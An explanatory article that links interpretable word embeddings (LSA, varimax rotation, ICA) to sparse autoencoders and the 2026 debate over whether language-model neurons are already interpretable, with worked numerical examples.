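# What interpretable word embeddings teach about extracting features from language models

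## How do words and model activations become lists of numbers?

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A computer learns the list from the contexts the word appears in, so words with similar uses get similar lists. Each position in the list is called a dimension, or axis. In most word vectors, no single dimension has a meaning that a person could name. For decades, some researchers have tried to build vectors whose dimensions do have such meanings, called interpretable word embeddings. A high value in one dimension might mark words for food, and a high value in another might mark legal terms.

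Language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, also compute lists of numbers, one at every layer for each piece of text. Since 2023, much research on how these models work internally has relied on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope each direction will have a meaning they can name. Earlier researchers had the same hope for word vectors and faced the same practical questions: how to test whether a dimension is readable, whether a second run produces the same dimensions, and how much performance is lost by making vectors readable.

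### From a table of counts to word vectors

Latent semantic analysis (LSA), the oldest method in this line, began as a way to search documents. A search that only matches words misses documents that express the same idea in other words, and it returns documents that use the query's words in another sense. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) illustrates LSA's solution with the titles of nine technical memoranda from Bellcore, a telephone research company. Five titles concern human-computer interaction (c1 to c5) and four concern the mathematics of graphs (m1 to m4). Twelve content words occur in more than one title, and the table shows how many times each occurs in each title.

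| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | m1 | m2 | m3 | m4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| interface | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| computer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| user | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| system | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| response | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| time | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
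| EPS | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| survey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| trees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| minors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row is already a word vector with nine dimensions, though a poor one. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. "Human" and "user" are related in meaning but never share a title, so their cosine is 0, the same as for the unrelated words "human" and "minors".

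Singular value decomposition, a standard operation of linear algebra, factors the table $X$ into three smaller tables:

$$X = T\,S\,D'$$

$T$ has a row for each word and $D$ a row for each title ($D'$ is $D$ with rows and columns swapped). Within each matrix, the columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other. $S$ holds nine positive weights, called singular values. The two largest here are 3.34 and 2.54, and the smallest is 0.36. To compress the table, we keep the $k$ largest weights with their columns and drop the rest. No other table built from $k$ dimensions has a smaller squared error relative to the original. With $k = 2$, the compressed table retains about 57 percent of the original's sum of squared entries.

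Each word now has two numbers, its row of $T$ multiplied by the two weights. "Human" becomes (0.73, −0.28), "user" (1.34, 0.15) and "minors" (0.10, 1.14). The cosine of "human" and "user" has risen from 0 to 0.89, while that of "human" and "minors" has fallen to −0.27. "Human" and "user" never appear in the same title, but both appear in titles with "interface", "computer", "system" and "EPS". Two dimensions are too few to store each word's pattern of occurrence separately, so words that appear with many of the same words end up close together.

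The same effect helps a search for "human computer interaction". Plain matching returns c1, c2 and c4. It misses c3, "The EPS user interface management system", and c5, "Relation of user-perceived response time to error measurement", which share no indexed word with the query. LSA treats the query as a tiny new document and adds up the rows of $T$ for its two indexed words, (0.22, −0.11) for "human" and (0.24, 0.04) for "computer". The sum is (0.46, −0.07). On the same scale c3 lies at (1.54, −0.33) and c5 at (0.94, 0.28), which gives cosines of almost 1.00 and 0.90. The best of the graph titles, m4, reaches 0.05. (Anyone who repeats the sum from the journal will meet two values for c3's second entry in $D$, −0.03 and −0.13. The second is right, and Deerwester and colleagues have it in their manuscript.)

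Title c5 only just exceeds the example's threshold of 0.9 because its three indexed words occur with "computer" in only one title, c2, and never with "human". The words of c3 are linked to the query through three titles, c1, c2 and c4. Compressing the table raises the entry for "human" from 0 to 0.38 in c3 and from 0 to 0.18 in c5, but lowers it from 1 to 0.16 in c1, where the word actually occurs. Deerwester and colleagues welcomed these changes because they considered the choice of words in any one title partly accidental.

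They also picked the titles and words so that two dimensions would suffice. Their real tests used collections of one to two thousand abstracts and about 100 dimensions. On one collection, MED, average precision (the share of returned documents that are relevant) rose from about 0.20 to 0.50 as the number of dimensions increased from 10 to 100. LSA beat plain word matching on MED but only equalled it on the other collection, CISI. Their only goal was retrieval, and they did not try to interpret the dimensions.

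### Better weights, and vectors by prediction

Raw counts give too much weight to common words and long documents. A standard correction, positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), compares how often a word $w$ and a context $c$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PPMI}(w,c) = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}\right)$$

The table above has 29 word occurrences. "Human" accounts for 2 of them and title c1 for 3, so if words were distributed among the titles at random, the expected count of "human" in c1 would be 2 × 3 / 29 ≈ 0.21. The actual count is 1, about 4.83 times as many, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio gives a PPMI of 2.27. "System" also occurs once in c2, but "system" is common and c2 is long, so the expected count is 4 × 6 / 29 ≈ 0.83 and the PPMI is only 0.27. The maximum in the formula replaces negative values with zero, including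 the minus infinity that a count of zero would produce. In large bodies of text, the contexts are usually the words within a few places on either side, not whole documents, and singular value decomposition can compress the PPMI table just as it does raw counts.

Two later methods skip the decomposition. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, starts from random vectors and moves through the text word by word. In its best-known version, each step slightly adjusts a word's vector to raise its dot product with the vectors of neighbouring words and lower its dot product with the vectors of a few randomly drawn words. (The dot product multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the results.) GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published at Stanford in 2014, returns to the table of counts and fits the dot product of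 two word vectors, plus a constant for each word, to the logarithm of the pair's count, giving rare pairs less weight. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that the best-known version of word2vec implicitly factors a table of pointwise mutual information, shifted by a constant, which helps explain why the results resemble those of the older method. All of these vectors are dense, meaning that almost none of their entries are zero.

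They also give each word a single vector regardless of its meaning in a given sentence, a defect that Deerwester and colleagues had already described. The vector for "bank" is therefore a weighted average of the word's senses and may resemble none of them.

### What a language model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, as with a word embedding. Each layer then updates the vector, adding information from earlier tokens. The vector a layer computes for a token is called an activation. The activation for "bank" therefore varies with the text before it. Researchers can collect billions of activations, whereas LSA had only a few thousand words to represent.

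Each layer contains a block of units called neurons, and each neuron's output is one entry in that block's activation vector. A neuron doesn't always stand for one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

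The leading explanation for such mixtures is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in Korean. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually active, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. As the features became sparser (more often zero), it represented more of them, first in opposite pairs and then as the five corners of a pentagon.

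Sparsity matters because features that are active together can interfere with each other. When five features are represented in two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon, neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. If one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbours each receive a false signal of 0.31, and the two far corners receive −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every signal and setting negative results to zero leaves only the true feature, at 0.69. But if two features with one corner between them are active, each true signal shrinks to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is below the 0.31 threshold, while the corner between them receives 0.62, which is above it. The output then contains only a feature that was not active. A network can work well despite such errors only if they are rare, which requires that few features be active together. Because the five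 directions share two axes, each axis also responds to several features.

Even without superposition, training can produce a neuron that responds to several different inputs. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to only one input, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours a neuron that responds to two inputs.

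Researchers now disagree about how mixed neurons are. In August 2026 Turner, Wu and Batson, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, started from the older view that neurons are mixed. Two months later Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers, himself among them, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimates that about 90 percent of these sides in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations. Other work supports this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an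 Interpretable Basis*, found that short descriptions fit neurons.

Some of the disagreement comes from whether researchers look at a neuron's inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. The case for replacing neurons is weaker for large current models than it looked in 2023, when most of the work on SAEs began.

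### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE starts from the assumption that an activation $x$ is approximately a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, with most of the weights $f_i$ equal to zero:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The set of directions is the dictionary. Neither the directions nor the weights are known beforehand, so the SAE has to learn both. Its encoder computes the weights from the activation, and its decoder puts the activation back together. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, these are

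$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The encoder subtracts the offset $b_d$, takes the dot product of the result with each row of the matrix $W_e$, adds a constant for each feature, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). This is the same procedure as in the pentagon example, but the directions and thresholds are learned. The columns of $W_d$, each of length one, are the dictionary directions. From here on, "feature" means one of these directions together with the values it takes on text. For the network with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 most closely. It included features for Arabic script and for DNA sequences.

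Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a large sample of activations (eight billion in that study):

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the sum of the weights, and the number $\lambda$ sets its strength. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, a high $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse copy, and a low one does the reverse. The directions must have length one because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking all the weights and lengthening the directions to match.

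The penalty also makes weights too small, a problem called shrinkage. Suppose an activation is exactly one dictionary direction at strength 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. A weight of 1 gives a reconstruction error of 0 and a penalty of 0.2, for a total of 0.2. A weight of 0.9 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total of 0.19, so training favors the smaller weight. Shu and colleagues describe two fixes. The gated SAE determines whether a feature is active separately from how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first step. The TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest weights.

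Some methods find sparse weights more exactly than a plain encoder does. Bricken and colleagues tried several but chose the encoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't use.

LSA and the SAE are closely related. LSA also represents each column of the word table as a weighted sum of learned directions, the columns of $T$, and Bricken and colleagues note that their own decomposition is an ordinary matrix factorization. But LSA's singular value decomposition allows no more directions than the data have dimensions, keeps them perpendicular, and can use all of them for every title. An SAE usually has many times more directions than dimensions, allows them to overlap, and is trained with a penalty that pushes it to use as few as possible for any one activation.

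### From 1988 to 2026

- **1988:** Dumais, Furnas and colleagues, in *Using latent semantic analysis to improve access to textual information*, introduce LSA, which compresses a table of word counts into a few dense dimensions.
- **Early 2000s:** Independent component analysis, which looks for axes whose values are as statistically independent as possible, reaches word data, and latent Dirichlet allocation (2003) models each document as a mixture of topics.
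- **2012:** Non-negative sparse embedding gives each word a few positive values and zeros elsewhere.
- **2013–2014:** Word2vec and GloVe learn dense vectors by prediction and by weighted fitting.
- **2023:** Bricken and colleagues, and separately a group around Hoagy Cunningham, use SAEs to split the activations of small language models into sparse features.
- **2024:** Anthropic and OpenAI train SAEs on the much larger models Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.
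- **2026:** *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* still uses an encoder, a decoder and a two-part loss of the same form.

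## Why can the axes of a dense word vector usually not be read?

Most uses of word vectors depend only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. Rotating all the vectors together around the origin preserves both but gives every word a new set of numbers. Infinitely many sets of axes would therefore work equally well, and nothing in the usual training methods favors a set that a person could read.

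Two dimensions are enough to show this. In the middle column below, the first dimension is high for animals and the second for vehicles. The right-hand column shows the vectors for the same four words rotated by 45 degrees.

| | Original axes | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| cat | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.566, 0.707) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−0.707, 0.707) |
| bus | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.566, 0.707) |

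The dot product of "dog" and "cat" is 0.9 before the turn and 0.707 × 0.566 + 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.9 after it. "Cat" and "bus" stay at 0.18, and the other four pairs also keep their values. But neither axis now picks out animals or vehicles. All four words have the same value on the second axis, and the words with the largest values on the first, ignoring signs, are "dog" and "car". Animals are still positive on the first axis and vehicles negative, which a careful reader could spot. But in a vector with 300 dimensions, an arbitrary turn mixes many such contrasts into every axis, so a reader can no longer guess what an axis means from the signs.

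The general rule takes one line. Let the rows of $U$ be word vectors and the rows of $V$ context vectors, and let $R$ be a rotation, which means that $R$ times its transpose $R'$ is the identity matrix. Then

$$(UR)(VR)' = U R R' V' = U V'$$

Word2vec and GloVe fit only the products in $UV'$, apart from GloVe's constants, which a rotation doesn't change. Applying the same rotation to $U$ and $V$ leaves these products unchanged, so the rotated vectors fit the data exactly as well as the originals. The random starting values therefore largely determine the axes, even when two runs arrange the words in almost the same way. Replacing $U$ with $UA$ and $V$ with $V(A^{-1})'$, for any invertible matrix $A$, also leaves $UV'$ unchanged, but unlike a rotation, it can stretch the space and change which words are close to each other.

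### The axes that singular value decomposition picks

Singular value decomposition (SVD) does fix its axes. The first axis is the direction along which the squared values of the data have the largest sum, and each later axis is the direction with the largest sum among those perpendicular to all earlier axes. If the data average zero, this ranks the axes by variance. The directions are unique unless two of the sums are equal.

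Variance is a poor guide to meaning, as the four words show. On the original axes, the squared values add up to 1.82 for each dimension. On the turned axes they add up to 1.64 and 2.00, and 2.00 is the maximum for any direction. SVD would therefore turn the table's readable column into the unreadable one, and its first dimension would be identical for all four words. Halving the two vehicle vectors, as a weighting that plays down vehicles would, brings SVD's axes within 5 degrees of the animal and vehicle axes, although the words still mean the same.

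This also explains why the nine Bellcore titles gave two dimensions that a person can more or less read, with "human" and "user" high on the first and "minors" high on the second. The titles on human-computer interaction carried more weight than those on graphs, and the two groups shared only the word "survey", whereas larger collections rarely divide so cleanly.

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, built word vectors from a large collection of web pages. In one of their SVD models, the nearest neighbours of "pear" are all fruits ("mango", "plum", "cranberry", "blueberry" and "melon"). But the dimension on which "pear" has its largest value is hard to interpret. The words at its positive end are "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search", and those at its negative end are "sound",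 "need", "s", "species" and "award". The rest of the vector is no more helpful, because "pear" has small positive or negative values on several hundred dimensions, as do abstract nouns and function words. The SVD models were still among the best that Murphy and colleagues compared on tests against human judgements of word similarity and category.

Deerwester and colleagues saw no need for readable axes. They listed as one difference from earlier work that their method retrieves documents "without rotation or interpretation of the underlying axes". Their search ranks documents by the cosine between document and query, so rotating the space would not have changed any ranking. Naming about 100 factors would have taken a lot of work without improving the search results.

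Deerwester and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal by Matthew Koll whose axes were closer to readable. Koll chose seven documents that barely overlapped in vocabulary, made each one an axis, and placed words and other documents in relation to them. Anyone could tell what an axis stood for by reading its document. But seven axes can't represent much, and Deerwester and colleagues thought success required a high-dimensional space. They used "semantic" in the name of their own method to mean only the pattern of correlations in how words appear in documents.

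### Rotating towards simple structure

Psychologists had faced the same problem decades earlier. They gave people batteries of mental tests and explained the correlations between the scores by a few underlying factors, such as verbal or numerical ability. The factors could be rotated and still explain the correlations equally well. In the 1930s and 1940s, Louis Thurstone argued for choosing the rotation with what he called simple structure, in which each test depends on only a few factors and each factor has near-zero weights on many tests.

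Henry Kaiser turned this idea into a formula in 1958, under the name varimax. For a table with $p$ rows (here words) and entries $a_{ij}$, varimax chooses the rotation that makes the following quantity largest:

$$V = \sum_j \left[ \frac{1}{p}\sum_i a_{ij}^4 - \left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_i a_{ij}^2\right)^2 \right]$$

The bracket is the variance of the squared entries in column $j$. It is large when a column has a few big entries and many close to zero, and it is zero when all the entries are the same size. On the original axes of the four-word example, the squared entries of the first column are 1, 0.81, 0 and 0.01, with a variance of 0.207. The second column has the same variance, so $V$ is 0.414. After the turn, the squared entries are 0.5, 0.32, 0.5 and 0.32 in one column and all 0.5 in the other, so $V$ falls to 0.008. No rotation of these four words gives a higher $V$ than the original axes.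 Varimax applied to the SVD's output would therefore recover the animal and vehicle axes, though possibly in a different order or with their signs flipped.

Later users of latent semantic analysis (LSA) borrowed the method when they wanted to name the factors. In *Uncovering the Intellectual Core of the Information Systems Discipline*, Anna Sidorova, Nicholas Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2008) ran LSA on the abstracts of three academic journals, rotated the factors with varimax and used the result to describe five main areas of research. They needed names for the factors because they were describing a field, whereas a search engine can work without them.

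Such a rotation can discover real structure as well as make the table tidier, as Karl Rohe and Muzhe Zeng showed in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. If the true underlying values have heavy tails, with most near zero and a few very large, then rotating them makes them look less extreme, and under the right conditions varimax recovers the true axes. If the values are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the data look the same from every angle, so there are no particular axes to recover. Independent component analysis depends on the same distinction.

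In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (2017), Sungjoon Park, JinYeong Bak and Alice Oh applied several rotation methods from factor analysis to trained word2vec and GloVe vectors. They compared the rotated vectors with the originals and with sparse vectors that had more dimensions. The rotated vectors did better than both in tests of readability, without losing performance.

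A strict rotation guarantees the second half of that result. It leaves every cosine and distance unchanged, and multiplying by $R'$ recovers the old vectors exactly, so any gain in readability comes without losing information. This makes rotation a demanding baseline for other methods. A method that discards information to make vectors readable should at least produce more readable dimensions than a rotation does.

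Rotation yields only as many axes as the vectors have dimensions, whatever criterion is used to choose the rotation. In the pentagon example of superposition, at most one of the five corners can lie on an axis, no matter how the axes are rotated. If word vectors or activations hold many more meanings than dimensions, only a larger dictionary of overlapping directions can give each meaning its own direction.

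### Why neurons are a different case

Unlike the dimensions of a word vector, the neurons in a language model cannot be rotated without changing what they compute. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, to its own input alone. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.414, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the axes on which the function acts have a special status in the network itself.

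Between the layers, a model's vectors are more like word vectors. Each layer uses matrices to read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream. Apart from some details of how models rescale this vector, one could rotate it, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same output. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the stream. The nonlinearity singles out the direction of that fixed vector, but the vector's individual entries need not mean anything.

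Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, the usual name for the block of neurons in a layer). She thinks superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also points to a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the neuron blocks than there are neurons.

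If she is right, the case for using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends on which part of the model it is trained on. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on activations from a block of neurons, which already has favoured axes. Many later SAEs are trained on the residual stream, where reading single coordinates makes little more sense than it does in the word vector for "pear".

Even a favoured axis may not be readable. Bricken and colleagues showed how training for accurate prediction can favour a neuron that responds to two unrelated inputs. Whether real neurons have functions we can name is a question for experiment, and researchers reopened it in late 2026.

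### How readable are real neurons?

Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that supplied the best-known early examples of mixed neurons. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it was responding to a V shape that they share. In another example, the network seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons so that it could be recovered later, but he found that no later neuron uses that combination.

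He also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He now counts 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer as easily interpretable, a layer where he and his colleagues had originally found almost none. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were forcing unrelated concepts to share scarce neurons, these versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures. This is the strongest part of his case because it tests that prediction directly, though in a vision model.

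His evidence for language models is more preliminary. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron sides in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand some 2 to 4 percent. Estimates from 2023 were far lower. The median neuron in the small model of Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. The models and tools have changed since then, but so has the definition of a single job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge who saw only the list of inputs might count two.

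Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, tried to make the claim more precise in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. They ran three kinds of test:

- They set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent.
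- They traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.
- They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, a judge model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. Values simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off, counting only strong activations.

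The 95 percent figure is the least impressive of these results. A neuron for Colorado is inactive on nearly all random text, so even a vague description would distinguish the text that activates it from random text. The simulation is a harder test because the simulated values have to work inside the model.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the most detailed reply to the sparsity result, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families that are not mixture-of-experts models. Even if every neuron had a perfect description,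 nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to follow a single step of the model.

inneratom-ai also questions the 7.8 percent of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept, because their count left out a shared expert that is active on every token. Including it raises the share to about 18 percent under the same rule, or 12 percent if one ranks all the neurons together.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks for the same tests on gibberish, on attempts to break a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, because interpretability matters most when a model meets something unfamiliar. The post reports no such experiments, but the request is fair, since a description drawn from ordinary text may fail on the inputs that safety researchers care about.

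Because Shone and Dunlap study neurons' outputs, they avoid part of the argument over what counts as one concept. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the automatic description of the neuron that contributes "John" doesn't mention John, because it covers only the texts that activate the neuron. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were less local. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

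*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a second post by the same two researchers, tested whether neurons are useful. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer the model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

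Other researchers were less convinced by the larger claim, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news item based on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

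## What does independent component analysis find in word vectors?

Any rotation of a set of word vectors fits the data equally well, so researchers can look for one they can interpret. Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses the axes whose values are as statistically independent of each other as possible. Engineers developed it to separate mixed signals. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) explains it with the example of two people speaking at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker. ICA recovers both voices from the recordings alone.

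In word vectors, the voices correspond to properties such as being a food or being Italian, and every dimension is a microphone that picks up a mixture of them. If each column of $X$ is one word's vector, the model is

$$X = AS$$

Each row of $S$ holds the values of one hidden property, called a component or source, for all the words. The mixing matrix $A$ holds the weights. ICA estimates both from $X$. In the basic version $A$ is square, so there are as many components as dimensions.

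### From uncorrelated to independent

Two quantities are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. This is a stronger condition than having no correlation. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, illustrates the difference with four equally likely points: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two coordinates have no correlation, but if the first is 1, the second must be 0. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes each coordinate 0.71 or −0.71 with equal probability, whatever the other one is, so the coordinates are now independent. Both pairs of axes give uncorrelated coordinates with equal variances, so singular value decomposition (SVD) can return either pair, while independent component analysis (ICA) selects the second because its coordinates are independent.

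ICA starts by subtracting the mean of each dimension. It then whitens the data, which means finding uncorrelated axes, usually with SVD, and rescaling each to a variance of one. Call the result $Z$. If the components also have a variance of one and no correlation, so that $SS'/n = I$ for $n$ words, then $Z = QS$ for some matrix $Q$, and

$$I = \frac{ZZ'}{n} = Q\,\frac{SS'}{n}\,Q' = QQ'$$

So $Q$ can only be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Whitening therefore roughly halves the number of parameters left to estimate, from the 90,000 entries of a 300-dimensional mixing matrix to the 44,850 angles that specify a rotation.

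ICA chooses the rotation using an idea from the central limit theorem: a sum of independent quantities usually looks more like a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, than the individual quantities do. An axis that mixes several components should therefore look more Gaussian than one that lines up with a single component, so ICA rotates the axes until the values along them are as far from Gaussian as possible. One way to measure how far is kurtosis, which for values $y$ with mean zero and variance one is the average of $y^4$ minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive when most values are near zero and a few are very large, and negative for flat distributions.

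Suppose a component is 0 for 90 percent of words, 3.16 for 5 percent and −3.16 for the other 5 percent. Its variance is 1, its average fourth power is 10, and its kurtosis is 7. An axis at an angle $\theta$ from the component $s_1$ towards the component $s_2$ has the kurtosis

$$\mathrm{kurt}(s_1)\cos^4\theta + \mathrm{kurt}(s_2)\sin^4\theta$$

| Components | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
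| two sparse | 7 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 7 |
| one sparse, one Gaussian | 7 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| two Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two sparse components, kurtosis peaks where the axis lines up with one of them. With one sparse and one Gaussian component, it peaks where the axis lines up with the sparse one. With two Gaussian components, kurtosis is the same at every angle.

The most common algorithm, FastICA, starts from a random rotation and improves it step by step. It often replaces the fourth power with $\log\cosh y$, which grows more slowly, so that a few words with extreme values don't dominate the result.

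Values that are far from Gaussian need not be sparse. In the four-point example, after rescaling to a variance of one, values along the original axes have a kurtosis of −1 and those along the turned axes have a kurtosis of −2. ICA therefore selects the turned axes, where no value is ever zero, while a method that looks for sparse values would keep the original axes. This difference matters less for word vectors, because their components mostly have positive kurtosis.

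### What the theorem guarantees

Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the ICA model is identifiable if the components are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and $A$ is square and invertible. Identifiable here means that the data determine the components up to order, sign and scale. The data can't determine those three properties because doubling a component and halving its column of $A$ leaves $X$ unchanged, as does flipping the signs of both or reordering the components along with their columns.

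The reason for excluding a second Gaussian is visible in the joint density of two independent Gaussian components with variance one:

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{2}\right)$$

The joint density of two independent Gaussian components with zero mean and equal variance depends only on the distance from the origin. After any rotation the density is the same and the two coordinates are still independent, so ICA cannot recover the original axes from the data. A single Gaussian component is not a problem, because once ICA has found all the others, only one perpendicular direction is left.

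Unlike SVD, ICA can recover the axes that generated the data, if the data came from the model ICA assumes. Whether word vectors fit that model has to be tested on data.

### Grammatical categories from e-mails and books

In *WordICA*, Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) applied ICA to counts of neighbouring words, continuing their work from *Emergence of Linguistic Features* (2005). Their smaller experiment used about 4.9 million words of e-mail from the Connectionists mailing list. They chose 100 words, counted how often each of 2,000 frequent words came directly after them, took the logarithms of the counts and extracted 10 components.

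Many of the components matched grammar. One was strong for singular nouns such as "model", "network" and "problem". Their plurals shared that component and had another one. "Psychology", "neuroscience" and "science" combined the noun component with one for academic fields. Modal verbs such as "can", "may" and "must" had their own component but shared none with other verbs. Other components mixed different kinds of words. One contained both possessive pronouns and words such as "learning" and "processing", and another combined "or" and "and" with "is" and "have". Honkela and colleagues attribute this mixing to the limit of 10 components, which is plausible, but this experiment alone can't confirm it.

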